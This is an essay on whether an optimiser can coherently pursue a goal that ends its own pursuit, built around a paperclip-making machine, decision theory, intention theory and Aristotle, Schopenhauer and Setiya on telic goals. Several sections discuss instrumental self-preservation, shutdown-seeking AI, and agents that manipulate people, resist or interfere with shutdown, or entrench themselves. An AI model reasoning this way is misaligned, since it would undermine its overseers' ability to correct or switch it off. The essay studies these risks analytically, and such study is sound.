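# Can an optimiser coherently pursue a goal whose completion ends the pursuit?

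## The puzzle, and what it means for a goal to be completed or exhausted

An optimiser, or maximiser, is an agent that ranks its available plans by some measure and chooses the highest-ranked one. The agent may be a person, a firm or a machine, and the measure may be almost anything, such as profit, years of life or the number of stamps in an album. Pursuing a goal takes resources, and some goals, pursued far enough, take all of them, including whatever the agent itself is made of, which ends the pursuit. Whether an agent can coherently aim at such a result is a question for decision theory, the philosophy of action, the economics of exhaustible resources, and agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents).

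A small example shows most of the difficulty. A machine, the clip-maker, has paperclips as its only goal. It has 100 units of free metal and 10 more in its own body, and each clip takes one unit. It can take itself apart as it works, down to a last component that bends itself into a clip. (No real machine could do quite that, but the puzzle doesn't depend on the engineering.) The clip-maker can stop when the free metal is gone, leaving 100 clips and an idle machine, or it can carry on until there are 110 clips, no machine and no metal left.

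One reaction is that the machine defeated its goal by pursuing it so completely, since it existed to make clips and has made clip-making impossible. Another is that the machine has finished, because its goal was clips, all the metal is now clips, and leaving the machine idle would have wasted ten units. Both reactions can seem obvious, and people who have them may be thinking of different goals or using "coherent" in different senses.

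### Where the paperclips come from

The clip-maker is a small-scale version of the paperclip maximiser, a well-known thought experiment about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to illustrate how a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains, could have a motive that no human has. Its sole goal is "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and Bostrom supposed that it might turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He was concerned with what happens to everyone else, and did not discuss what would happen to the factories once they ran out of material.

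The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits the first mention of the paperclip maximizer to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, on a mailing list. It explains that the name was changed because many readers thought the story was about people giving a machine the wrong instruction. Yudkowsky has since said he meant a machine whose internal processes settle on a goal nobody gave it. The difference hardly matters here, because the puzzle starts once the machine has its goal.

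### Terminal and instrumental goals

A terminal goal, or final end, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it serves another goal. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives fun and delicious food as examples of terminal goals and plastic as an example of an instrumental one, since people make plastic because it is useful.

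Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, puts the distinction into a simple formalism. An idealised decision-maker has a list of possible actions, a list of possible outcomes, a utility function U that gives each outcome a number, and a probability for each outcome given each action. The expected utility of an action A is then the sum, over all outcomes O, of

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

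and the decision-maker picks the action for which this sum is largest. His example is a sister with pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0; she survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. Giving penicillin therefore scores 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. No term in the calculation gives any value to penicillin. Instrumental value comes back only when one spells out the chain of causes between action and outcome, and then only as a shortcut in planning, which the planner should drop when the facts change. Someone who sets out to buy chocolate, and hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's supply, takes the car keys back out of their pocket.

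Suppose, then, that the clip-maker's utility function counts only clips and has no term for the machine's own survival. The machine may still have reason to preserve itself. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent with a goal that lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it by still existing then, so even an agent that places no final value on its survival will, under a fairly wide range of conditions, value survival as a means. The supplement on *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals* summarises this as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", but adds in a footnote that if the robot's destruction were somehow the most likely way to get the coffee delivered, a robot with no survival instinct might accept that more readily than a person would.

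While free metal remains, the clip-maker has good reason to look after its body, because its body makes the clips. If it started on its own working parts, it could end up with a handful of clips and a large heap of unused metal. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, a philosophical work on the Humean conception of the self, argues more generally that even an agent with a single end, such as making money, and more than enough resources for it has reason to use them sparingly, since that end may depend on subsidiary ends that also have to be achieved.

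Bostrom notes that the sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, which it now needs less. The clip-maker reaches a partly similar point at clip 101, when the only material left is its own body, which it still uses to make clips.

### Three ways for a pursuit to end

A goal is completed when the optimiser reaches a state in which nothing remains to be done for it, and exhausted when the optimiser runs out of means to pursue it, whether or not more would still be wanted. This distinction separates three cases that are easy to confuse.

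In the simplest case the goal is met. Suppose the clip-maker's goal was exactly 100 clips, and it has made 100. Its body is intact, and the ten units of metal in it no longer matter to the goal. One goal Bostrom imagines for a machine, counting the grains of sand on Boracay, is of this kind because the count has a last grain. But he notes that a machine whose goal is 32 paperclips might keep checking the count even after the goal is met, because it isn't certain there are 32 and each further check makes a mistake slightly less likely.

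In the next case, the goal has no limit but the means run out. If the clip-maker's body were instead made of plastic, which is useless for clips, the machine would still be in perfect working order after clip 100, and would make another clip if it had any metal. This is exhaustion without harm to the agent. Bostrom's other two examples of possible goals, calculating the decimals of pi indefinitely and maximising the number of paperclips in the machine's future lightcone (the region of space and time that it can still affect), both seem to end this way. The decimals of pi never end, but a computer can run out of energy to calculate them. Bostrom expects even an unlimited expansion into space to make paperclips to stop eventually, when the accelerating expansion of the universe has carried all remaining matter out of reach.

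In the last case, the final step consumes the agent. This can happen with a limited goal, as when the clip-maker's goal is exactly 110 clips and the step that completes it also removes the machine. It can also happen without any shortage of resources. Yudkowsky mentions a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck. He uses the example against the theory that people care only about their own states of mind, but it also fits this case, because she dies achieving her goal and leaves the world's resources much as they were.

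The original clip-maker, with a metal body and no upper limit on clips, combines exhaustion with the loss of the agent. This is partly why the case is hard to think about. Someone may be troubled that there is no 111th clip or that the machine is gone, and these concerns call for different replies.

It is also unclear whether the original clip-maker counts as having completed anything. If its goal is "as many clips as possible", then it achieved that goal with 110, the most it could make. If its goal is a ranking on which more clips are always better, then 111 would have been better but was not available. The same plan is best under both descriptions, which differ only over whether the plan's last moment counts as completion or exhaustion. Much of the disagreement over the puzzle may come from people hearing one description when others mean the other.

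### What the optimiser is counting

"Maximise paperclips" doesn't specify which quantity to maximise. *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the internet forum that did much to popularise the idea, first describes an agent that takes the action it believes will lead to the most paperclips existing. Then, "in more detail", it gives a utility function proportional to the number of clips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe, which is a different quantity. Bostrom's wording instead concerns manufacturing. He presumably meant output, but the phrase can also suggest a goal of being engaged in making clips. The AI Alignment Forum entry at one point describes the machine as maximising the number of squiggles "in its collection", which leaves it unclear whose collection it would be once the machine itself had been turned into squiggles.

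Three measures show how much this matters. The final count is the number of clips that exist at the end. Clip-hours are the total of how long each clip lasts. Working time is the time the machine spends making clips. Suppose the world ends after 1,000 hours, clips last until then, and the machine can work at any steady pace up to one clip an hour. If it makes N clips and finishes clip i at hour t(i), the final count is N, the clip-hours are the sum of 1,000 − t(i) over all the clips, and the working time is t(N), the hour it finishes the last one. Four plans compare as follows.

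| Plan | Final count | Clip-hours | Working time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clip an hour, all the metal | 110 | 103,895 | 110 |
| One clip an hour, free metal only | 100 | 94,950 | 100 |
| One clip every nine hours, all the metal | 110 | 55,055 | 990 |
| One clip every ten hours, free metal only | 100 | 49,500 | 1,000 |

The two plans that use up the body tie for first place by final count, regardless of speed. The faster of those two wins outright by clip-hours. The slowest plan is best by working time, and it leaves the body intact because the free metal alone can fill all 1,000 hours, so using the body would add nothing.

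The final count depends only on the end state. The other two also depend on what happened along the way, so they are examples of what decision theorists call utility over histories, which ranks whole courses of events and not just end states. An agent that cares about pursuit for its own sake needs a utility function of this wider kind.

The facts matter as well as the measure. Suppose that clips rust without a machine to tend them, and fall apart L hours after the machine is gone. The fast plan that uses all the metal then yields 5,995 + 110L clip-hours (as long as L is no more than 890, when the clips would outlast the world). Stopping at 100 clips and standing guard still yields 94,950. By clip-hours, using up the body is better only if L is above about 809. By final count, it takes an L of 890, since otherwise no clips are left at the end. At L = 850, then, the two measures rank these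 two plans in opposite orders. (A cleverer machine would stand guard until hour 990 and only then start on itself, which would bring the final count back to 110.)

### Four meanings of "coherent"

In the most minimal sense, an agent is coherent if its preferences are consistent. This requires them to be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes the agent prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive, meaning that if it prefers 110 clips to 100 and 100 to 90, it prefers 110 to 90. An agent can consistently prefer 110 clips and no machine to 100 clips and a machine, or the reverse. Those who think pursuit is only a means, and that finishing is therefore success, rely mainly on this sense. They sometimes also cite the coherence theorems, which connect inconsistent preferences with avoidable losses.

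Consistent preferences do not guarantee that there is a best plan. If the 1,000-hour limit is removed and plans are ranked by working time, making one clip every ten hours is worse than making one every twenty, which is worse than making one every forty, and there is no slowest pace. The machine can compare any two plans without contradiction, but no plan is best. Coherence in this sense, which requires a best plan, is what matters to those who argue that maximising fails when there is no best time to finish. Economists who study how to use up a fixed stock also use this sense when they look for the conditions under which a best schedule exists. The possibility that no plan is best also partly explains the appeal of satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough, because a satisficer can act without a best plan.

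An aim is self-defeating, in the sense the philosopher Derek Parfit made familiar, when successfully following it causes that same aim to be achieved less well. The complaint that the clip-maker's devotion undoes its goal is a charge of self-defeat, and assessing it requires choosing a measure of success. Measured by the final count, the machine that consumes itself makes 110 clips when it could have made 100. But if working time is what counts, a machine that runs at full speed because it cares only about clip-making gets 110 hours instead of a possible 1,000, though one might blame its planning rather than its aim.

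The remaining sense of coherence has less to do with ranking outcomes than with whether a goal is something to live by, one that can keep giving an agent reasons to act. Those who think that completing what one lives for is self-destructive rely on this sense most. They have in mind telic activities, such as building a house, which finish when they reach an end point, as opposed to atelic ones, such as going for a walk. Others reply to this worry that pursuit can itself be the goal, renewed by new ends. It is not clear that the worry applies to the clip-maker, which may have no life to find empty, but it readily applies to people. A lexicographer who has just finished a dictionary after forty years may have consistent preferences and have followed the best plan available, yet have no idea what to do next.

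## The view that pursuit is only a means, so that finishing is success

The standard answer in decision theory, and in much formal work on artificial agents, is that the clip-maker has done well. A maximiser ranks outcomes, and this one makes clips to reach higher-ranked ones. Once no higher-ranked outcome is within reach, further activity would gain it nothing, and stopping loses it nothing because activity was never part of its goal. On this view, if a maximiser runs out of metal too soon, the fault is bad planning rather than excess devotion, since a more careful machine with the same devotion would have made more clips.

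### Ranking end states

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model of an agent for which this answer is true by construction. They wanted to show that powerful agents will tend to seize resources under very general assumptions about their goals, but the model is also an exact statement of the outcome view. It divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action for each, and some actions require it to have committed the right resources. Actions change the regions' states and may use up or produce resources. A plan is a finite series of such steps, and its last action in every region must be HALT.

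The agent's utility function gives a number to the state of each region and adds the numbers up. If a plan takes the universe through the states s(0), s(1), …, s(k), its value is

U(s(0), s(1), …, s(k)) = U(s(k))

so only the last state counts, and the agent carries out a plan for which this value is highest.

For the clip-maker, U(s(k)) is the number of clips at the end. Stopping when the free metal is gone scores 100, and using up the body scores 110. Neither the hours of work nor the stillness afterwards affects these scores. Every plan in the model finishes with HALT, so ending can't count against a plan when it is compared with the others.

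On the outcome view, the machine's ability to make clips is worth only what its use would add to the final state, so losing it doesn't matter when there is no metal anywhere. The ability can be worth a lot if more metal may arrive. Suppose that after clip 100 the machine has fuel for ten more hours, just enough to take itself apart, and that a truck may turn up next week with fresh fuel and 190 units of metal. Taking itself apart adds ten clips for certain. Powering down to wait adds 200 if the truck comes (190 from the load, then ten from the body) and none if it doesn't, so the machine should wait if it puts the chance of the truck above 5%. This is the instrumental reason for self-preservation that Bostrom described.

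This argument is somewhat circular, because a utility function that depends only on final states gives pursuit no value of its own. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves expect their theorems to seem trivial to readers who already find the informal arguments obvious. The model does show that an agent of this kind can have consistent preferences and a best plan, although it uses only finite sets, to avoid the problems that infinite strategy spaces cause. It doesn't show whether any given agent, let alone a person, has such a utility function.

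The model also places the agent outside the regions it acts on. HALT needs no resources, so an agent with nothing left can still perform it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they would ideally model the agent as continuous with its environment. The clip-maker's body is part of the world and also does the choosing and bending, so one has to add a rule that a plan stops when the last component is gone, but this rule still leaves 110 ranked above 100.

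### Saving whatever will yield more later

A paperclip maximiser that began by bending the nearest metal into clips, perhaps even its own arm, would be bad at maximising. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that resources are never detrimental, because they can only widen an agent's choices, and that they have positive value whenever the best plan includes an action that requires them. They use the term "cheap lunch" for a strategy that uses resources without permanently depleting them, as when an agent uses energy to make solar panels that later replace that energy.

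Suppose the clip-maker can spend 20 of its 100 free units of metal on a digger, which can bring up 60 units from a seam. The machine then has 140 free units. When the seam is empty, it can melt down the digger for 20 more and its own body for the last 10. That makes 170 clips, against 110 for a machine that started making clips at once. While it is digging, the machine with the better plan may have no clips.

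*Universal Paperclips*, a 2017 browser game by Frank Lantz, works in much the same way. The player plays a machine that makes paperclips and soon has to spend clips to make more. *2017: Universal Paperclips*, an essay on the game and its history, reproduces screens on which a clip factory takes 22 quadrillion clips to build and a space probe takes 100 quadrillion, so a player who refused to spend any clips would never leave Earth.

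Schmalzer (2019), in *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, also describes the game's ending. After the machine has converted the rest of the universe, the player takes the machine itself apart piece by piece, with its memory last. The player then presses the original "Make Paperclip" button 120 times to use up what remains. The button goes grey, and the screen shows about thirty septendecillion clips (a three followed by 55 zeros). Schmalzer calls the last conversion paradoxical. It is odd, because the machine has no parts left and something still has to make the final clips. The player makes them and, like the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, isn't made of anything in that universe. But there is no paradox in the final count, which is the most that the matter in Lantz's universe allows.

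Players don't always take the ending so calmly. A writer for Vice describes messaging a friend whose screen had long shown that he had explored 0.000000000000% of the universe. Then the figure began to move, and over a few hours it reached 20%. The friend became unexpectedly choked up and asked the writer to hold his hand. Lantz says people play because making the number go up is fun. Someone who enjoys that will miss it when it stops, so the friend had something to lose that the machine in the game did not. His distress is some evidence that people value pursuit for itself, at least in games, but it isn't evidence about an agent that values only the number.

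### When the clips need looking after

With no more metal coming, the final count always favours dismantling. By the fuller definition in the LessWrong entry, which counts how long each clip lasts, the machine can have a reason to stay in one piece, as it did when clips rusted without it. Suppose now that unguarded clips fall apart at 1% a year, that a machine standing guard can cut this to 0.5%, and that the world has no end date. If a fraction d of the clips falls apart each year, N clips yield

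N + N(1 − d) + N(1 − d)² + … = N / d

clip-years in all. At 1% a clip lasts 100 years on average, and at 0.5% it lasts 200.

A machine that dismantles itself immediately leaves 110 unguarded clips, which yield 110 / 0.01 = 11,000 clip-years. A machine that stands guard permanently has only 100 clips, but it halves their decay rate, so they yield 100 / 0.005 = 20,000. If g is the decay rate under guard, the two plans are equal when 100 / g = 11,000, or when g is about 0.91%. A machine that can slow the decay only to 0.95% gets about 10,526 clip-years from guarding, so it would do better to turn itself into ten extra clips. Guarding is better only if it extends the average life of a clip by more than a tenth, because dismantling the machine adds a tenth to the number of clips.

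This assumes that the machine must choose once and for all. If it can choose when to act, and its own body doesn't rust, it should guard the hundred clips until the last one has gone and only then turn itself into ten more. On average, guarding yields 20,000 clip-years and the new clips add 1,000. Even the machine that guards poorly should wait, since it would get about 11,526 clip-years. Neither machine gains by hurrying, because the ten new clips are worth 1,000 clip-years whenever it makes them. Similar reasoning can easily lead to plans that postpone production for ever. The calculations also assume that a year after the machine has gone counts for as much as a year before.

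Either way, the machine keeps its body, like any other asset, for as long as using it adds more clips to the total than turning it into clips would.

### Would a maximiser value its copies?

In the LessWrong discussion *ethical dilemmas for paperclip maximizers*, contributors argued about whether a paperclip maximiser could regard itself as only a means. One thought it would have to place some value on its own form, because otherwise it might destroy itself to make paperclips. Since it values only paperclips, it would then have to count itself as a kind of paperclip, and would probably end up building copies of itself.

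Another contributor replied that this argument wrongly assumes that whatever an agent needs to reach its goal must also be one of its explicit goals. A maximiser only has to know that copies lead to more clips, and if a copy becomes inefficient, it can take the copy apart for the metal. People open car doors to get to the shops without finding any inherent value in doing so. When the doubter restated the argument without the word "value", the reply was that someone can see no virtue in growing cocoa beans and still not be tempted to break up the farms and build chocolate out of their atoms. The doubter came round to treating the matter as a problem in logic or physics, about how to divide effort between maximisers and clips over the period in question.

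Suppose the world will end in 60 hours and the clip-maker bends one clip an hour. Alone, it makes 60 clips. If it first builds a copy of itself, which takes five hours and ten units of metal, the two machines can make 110 clips in the remaining 55 hours, 90 from the remaining free metal and the last 20 from their own bodies. Building the copy at the start and taking it apart at the end both increase the total number of clips.

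The plan depends on the copy keeping the goal. The computer scientist Venkat Arun argues that, without a central authority to enforce paperclip production, natural selection would favour machines that put slightly more energy into copying themselves and slightly less into making clips, until those machines dominated. Lantz built a version of this into *Universal Paperclips*, where some of the player's self-copying probes turn against the mission. On one screen the player has lost 5.9 octillion of 77.6 octillion probes to this "value drift". Drift makes building copies riskier, and a careful maximiser would allow for the losses before building any, but it gives the maximiser no reason to value copies for themselves.

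### When an agent may drop a goal

Researchers who study intention have asked when an agent that has committed to a goal may give it up. In 1990 the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque published one of the most influential formal theories of this kind, drawing on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman. *Cohen and Levesque*, a page from a 1994 survey of agent theories, lists seven properties that they required of a reasonable theory of intention. For example, agents should believe that what they intend is possible, keep track of whether they are succeeding, and be inclined to try again if they fail.

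The central notion in the theory is the persistent goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, restate the definition in a slightly revised form, which in simplified notation is

PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) and GOAL(x, ◇p) and [GOAL(x, ◇p) until BEL(x, p) or BEL(x, □¬p) or BEL(x, ¬q)]

Here x is the agent, p is what it wants to bring about, and q is its reason for keeping the goal. BEL and GOAL mark x's beliefs and goals, ◇p means that p will be true at some point, and □¬p means that it never will be. In words, the agent believes that p is false, wants it to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p is impossible, or that its reason no longer holds. Levesque and colleagues call an agent fanatically committed if it would drop the goal only in the first two cases.

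Even a fanatic stops when it believes its goal achieved or impossible. Levesque and colleagues assume that an agent with either belief "has no choice but to abandon the goal". Their example is a driver who follows a friend's car until he knows his way home. His goal is then satisfied, and if it was only his own, he may pull over and enjoy the scenery. If the two drivers had committed themselves jointly, he would still have to let his friend know. Completing a shared goal, unlike a private one, can therefore leave some work to do.

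In this theory, running out of resources can end a goal just as completing it does. If a clip-maker with a plastic body has used its 100 units of metal and has the persistent goal of making clip 101, it now believes that there will never be a clip 101, so it drops the goal, as it would have if it had made the clip. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991), which presents an alternative to Cohen and Levesque's formalism, requires an agent to believe that its goals are achievable, which is part of how it distinguishes goals from desires. On this account, the plastic clip-maker may still desire another clip, but it can't have one as a goal, and it isn't neglecting anything by standing idle. The same reply applies to the worry that the original clip-maker never makes its 111th clip.

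The reason q is also useful here. The clip-maker looks after its body for the sake of clips, so it can drop that goal when the body would add more to the count as metal. The theory doesn't cover the final moment, when no agent remains to believe that the goal has been achieved. Cohen and Levesque were modelling robots and people in conversation, who usually still exist after they achieve their goals.

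In *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents*, Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022) separate achievement goals from maintenance goals, a distinction made by designers of agent software that fits the dispute rather well. An agent adopts an achievement goal to reach some state, and drops the goal on getting there. An agent with a maintenance goal tries to maintain a state indefinitely, and to restore it if it lapses. In their example of a Mars rover, carrying out a particular experiment is an achievement goal, while always having enough battery charge to return to base is a maintenance goal. If the rover knows that continuing the experiment would leave it without that charge, they think it rational to suspend or abort the experiment.

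A clip-maker whose only goal is an achievement goal, to make as many clips as possible, will finish at 110. If it also has a maintenance goal, that a working clip-maker should always exist, it will stop at 100. People who accuse the machine of defeating itself may be assuming it has this second goal. But the rover needs its reserve of charge so that it can get back to base. On a last experiment, with nothing to return for, the reserve rule would only prevent some science, and an agent that cared only about results would drop it. A maintenance goal that an agent must keep indefinitely, even if the reason for it disappears, is closer to something the agent wants for its own sake.

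### An agent whose only goal is to stop

In the extreme case, an agent's only goal is to end its own activity. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose that developers build AI systems with shutdown as their single final goal. Such a system would press its off-button if it could, so developers have to block its access until it has completed its tasks. They might lock the button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and offer access in exchange for useful work. If the system secretly learns to hack, it will open the safe and switch itself off instead of using the skill against people. The goal therefore serves as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. Goldstein and Robinson also think shutdown is much easier to define, and to reward in training, than a goal like human flourishing.

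Their other argument concerns what happens after success. Bostrom's machine with a goal of 32 paperclips might keep checking its count after it had succeeded. Goldstein and Robinson call such behaviour entrenchment. They point out that a machine that wants at least a thousand clips may make a million to be safe, and continue until it competes with people for resources. Cohen and Levesque's agents avoid this because they stop once they believe they have achieved the goal, whereas a maximiser can always become a little more certain that it has. A system that has shut down can't entrench, since it is no longer there to double-check. A system that aims to shut down is also unlikely to believe wrongly that it has succeeded. Goldstein and Robinson appeal to Descartes's argument that any thinking agent can be certain that it exists. If shutdown means that the agent no longer exists, a thinking agent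 can be equally certain that it hasn't shut down yet.

They concede that a system might first try to entrench itself by disempowering humanity, in case a failed attempt at shutdown left it no second chance. They answer that picking a fight with humanity is a less reliable route to shutdown than making a reasonable attempt at it.

This goal is consistent. The system prefers being off to being on, and it succeeds at the moment it stops acting. It can never know that it has succeeded, but on the outcome view this makes no difference, because the agent ranks states of the world and not its experiences of them. Success the agent can't know about will seem absurd to anyone who thinks an agent must be able to enjoy its achievements. If an agent can coherently want its own end as a goal in itself, the clip-maker should be an easier case, since it accepts its end only to get ten more clips.

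The main objection to the proposal is practical. Soares and three colleagues argued in 2015 that a system that wants people to shut it down has a reason to manipulate them into doing so. Goldstein and Robinson separate two worries. The manipulation might hurt people, or it might work so well that developers would keep switching the system off and get little use from it. They reply that both are problems with the obstacles, and that developers can correct them, because a system that misbehaves in order to be switched off ends up switched off. If a system meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures instead, its developers can rebuild it so that bad behaviour leads only to a slow shutdown. During that shutdown it would have too little computing power to manipulate anyone or speed up the process, so doing the work would be the quicker way to get switched off.

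The reply is persuasive for systems whose first attempts at manipulation do little damage. It is weaker for a system whose first attempt might be catastrophic, and Goldstein and Robinson are open to the possibility that nobody could design adequate obstacles for a superintelligence. The outcome view explains why the danger arises, because an agent that treats everything except the result as a means will also treat the people around it as means.

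Soares and his colleagues preferred an agent that is indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button, but such an agent is hard to design. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems which suggest that an agent meeting a few mild-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, either to stop people from pressing it or to make them press it, even when doing so sets back its other goals. The clip-maker with a plastic body and no metal has no reason to survive, but a one-in-a-million chance of another delivery of metal would give it one. So an agent that values its existence only as a means may still resist being switched off if surviving gives it a chance to make one more clip.

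Even shutdown needs a careful definition. Goldstein and Robinson note that training might accidentally instil the goal of shutting down as many times as possible, which could make a system especially prone to entrenchment. A system whose goal was a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to protect itself while it was off. A system that regarded every copy of itself as the same individual might try to destroy the whole world to be certain that no copy was still running.

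## The view that completing what one lives for is self-destructive

People who finish what they have lived for may lose a good deal, unlike a system whose only goal is to be switched off, which loses nothing by succeeding. Some philosophers think people's loss is more than bad luck, because someone who builds a life around goals that can be completed is working to remove whatever gives that life its point. The argument goes back to a distinction Aristotle made.

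### Building and seeing

Aristotle, in *Metaphysics* Theta 6, separates two kinds of doing. A kinesis, usually translated as a movement or process, is incomplete for as long as it lasts. Someone who is learning something has not yet learnt it, and someone who is building a house has not yet built it. An energeia, usually translated as an activity or actuality, is complete at every moment. Someone who is seeing has already seen, and someone who is living well has already lived well. Slimming has to stop at some point, but living well doesn't. (The classicist M. F. Burnyeat argued that this passage, though Aristotle wrote it, doesn't belong where it now stands, and *Being as Activity* defends its place. The distinction itself doesn't depend on who is right.)

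In *Aristotle's Definition of Motion*, the philosopher Aryeh Kosman (1969) thinks the test is about an activity's end and has little to do with tenses or duration. On his reading, the end of building is having built, whereas the end of seeing is seeing itself. An energeia, such as seeing, may be brief, but its end is already achieved while it lasts.

Kosman draws a stronger conclusion about kinesis, or motion, which he calls "auto-subversive" because it is directed at a result that ends it. Aristotle defines motion as the actuality of what potentially is, as such. For example, a heap of bricks is potentially a house, but the bricks show this potential fully only while someone is building with them. Once the house is finished, they are no longer buildable. Building is therefore the active presence of a potential that it uses up.

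By contrast, people don't use up a skill such as speaking Greek by exercising it, and Kosman (2013), in *The Activity of Being*, adds that exercise often enriches a skill. A builder who has finished a house is still a builder. The clip-maker is in the same position for its first 100 clips, since finishing each clip ends the bending of one piece of metal and leaves the machine able to bend another. After that, making clips uses up the machine's skill along with the metal.

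It is still reasonable to build houses, since the builder wanted a house and got one, and Kosman admits that calling motion tragic may be extravagant. He speaks more readily of tragedy when people define themselves by processes that end on completion. They must sustain and destroy themselves at once, because fulfilling their desires destroys the self that those desires define. Kosman thinks advertisements for speed-reading encourage this by teaching people to value having read a book over reading it. He also warns against the opposite error of treating a mere means as an end, as when bureaucracy replaces service.

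### Pain and boredom

The nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought every human life was caught in a trap of this sort. He held that wanting something means lacking it, which is painful. Getting it ends the pain, but it also ends the desire, and with it the person's reason to do anything. The person then either forms a new desire, which brings new pain, or becomes bored, which Schopenhauer considered as hard to bear as want. He therefore thought that life swings like a pendulum between pain and boredom.

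The dilemma needs both halves. If wanting didn't have to hurt, people could escape boredom by always wanting something. Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, makes this reply with the example of a scientist who is trying to solve a problem. She would prefer to have solved it already, but her preference may be quite dispassionate, and she may enjoy each step towards the solution. To call this suffering is to exaggerate. (Nietzsche went further in his answer to Schopenhauer, and held that people want the resistance as well as the result.)

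This seems right, and it resolves the dilemma as Schopenhauer stated it. But Setiya thinks something is still wrong with the scientist's life, and that Schopenhauer partly saw what it was.

### Success as the loss of a purpose

Setiya is interested in a narrow kind of crisis, in which a person sees good reasons for everything they do, and may be succeeding at all of it, yet finds that a succession of achievements isn't enough. This is different from fearing death, regretting failure, or believing that nothing matters.

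His main case is John Stuart Mill, whose father had raised him to reform the world. In the autumn of 1826, aged 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for came about at that instant. He realised he would not, and felt he had nothing left to live for.

Mill later offered two explanations. One was that people find happiness only if they aim at something else, which Setiya finds bizarre, since Mill had already been aiming at the good of others. The other came from reading Wordsworth, whose poems gave him a pleasure that did not depend on struggle and would remain once people had removed the world's greater evils. Perhaps, then, his life had lacked anything good in itself. Relieving suffering matters because of the better things people can do once they are not suffering.

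Setiya tests this idea on the scientist. Suppose she is convinced that finding things out is worthwhile in itself, whether or not anyone ever applies her results. She solves one problem after another and can still feel that she is endlessly striving. A final theory that answered every question wouldn't help, because it would leave her with nothing to do. Setiya traces her trouble to the way her ends relate to time. It can't be a shortage of things that are good in themselves, since her days are full of them. Her ends, like Mill's project of reform, are telic, meaning that each has a point at which it is finished.

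His argument can be set out in four steps.

1. Having goals gives a life its purpose.
2. To pursue a goal is to try to complete it.
3. A completed goal can no longer guide what one does, so it no longer gives one's life purpose.
4. Therefore someone whose purpose comes from goals of this kind is engaged in removing that purpose from their life, one goal at a time.

Setiya compares living for goals one can complete to making friends for the sake of saying goodbye. He calls this a defect in the life itself, and describes the feeling of crisis as a dim awareness of it.

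Setiya agrees that people can find new goals, but he says the problem was never the risk of running out of them. A person relates to a new goal in the same way as to the last, as one more thing to finish and put away. Setiya therefore thinks a new job or a love affair in middle age will at most distract someone from this sort of crisis.

Living for ever wouldn't help either, because it would only add more projects of the same kind. Death is relevant because it makes people count. Someone with forty years left starts to ask how many more books or students there will be, and Setiya thinks this question arises only for telic ends. An immortal would never reach a final total, but would still be completing one project after another.

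*The Paradox of the End without End* (Vander Laan, 2018) finds a related puzzle about everlasting life in Christian thought. If an everlasting being could reach its highest good in a finite time, some longer-lasting state would be better, so that good wasn't the highest. If the highest good is to possess something for ever, the being never reaches it. Either way, the being seems to have no ultimate end. Aristotle's distinction suggests one answer to the second case. A being whose good is something like seeing has that good now, as fully as it can have it at any one time, even though it will never have finished. This answer helps less with the first case, since more seeing might still be better than less.

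Setiya's remedy is to care more about atelic activities, such as going for a walk, spending time with friends or studying philosophy. People can stop doing these things but can't complete them, so doing them doesn't use them up. He thinks people can keep their projects but change why they do them. Someone who used to study Aristotle in order to write an essay can instead write the essay in order to study Aristotle. The scientist can solve problems for the sake of working on them. She can also look back with appreciation on the ones she has solved, which has no end point either.

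He concedes that the escape is never complete. Nobody can do philosophy without reading a particular book or working through a particular problem, and even a walk consists of steps, each of which soon ends.

The second and third steps of the argument are plausible for telic goals, but the conclusion is easy to read as saying more than the steps support. Trying to complete a proof isn't the same as trying to have nothing left to prove. A doctor who cures a patient ends the treatment, but the doctor's aim was for the patient to be well, and the doctor would have been delighted if the patient had needed no treatment. The person who makes friends in order to say goodbye is absurd because the goodbye is their aim. At his most careful, Setiya says only that people aim at outcomes that rule out any further pursuit of those outcomes. That is true, but much less alarming than the suggestion that people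 are striving to empty their lives of meaning.

The scientist's aim also isn't self-defeating in Parfit's sense, because her success doesn't leave the theorem any less proved. But success may deprive her of a purpose. If she also cares about having one, she has two aims, and a life made up entirely of telic goals serves the second badly. This conclusion is more modest than Setiya's, but it seems enough to explain what happened to Mill.

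### The rock that stayed up

Someone who has both aims can face a worse problem than the one Setiya describes. Landau (1995), in *The Paradox of the End*, begins with the common experience of growing happier as a goal gets closer and then feeling rather empty on reaching it. If people lose their sense of purpose when they reach the goal, they have a reason not to reach it. But they also lose it if they stop trying, so it seems that they should both try and not try.

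This suggests that they had the order backwards, and that the goal was there for the sake of the striving. Landau thinks believing this makes matters worse. Once people see a goal as a pretext for keeping busy, it stops being important to them, and an unimportant goal can't make the work important. On Landau's account, the loss that Setiya ties to completion can come much earlier, as soon as someone works out why they wanted the goal.

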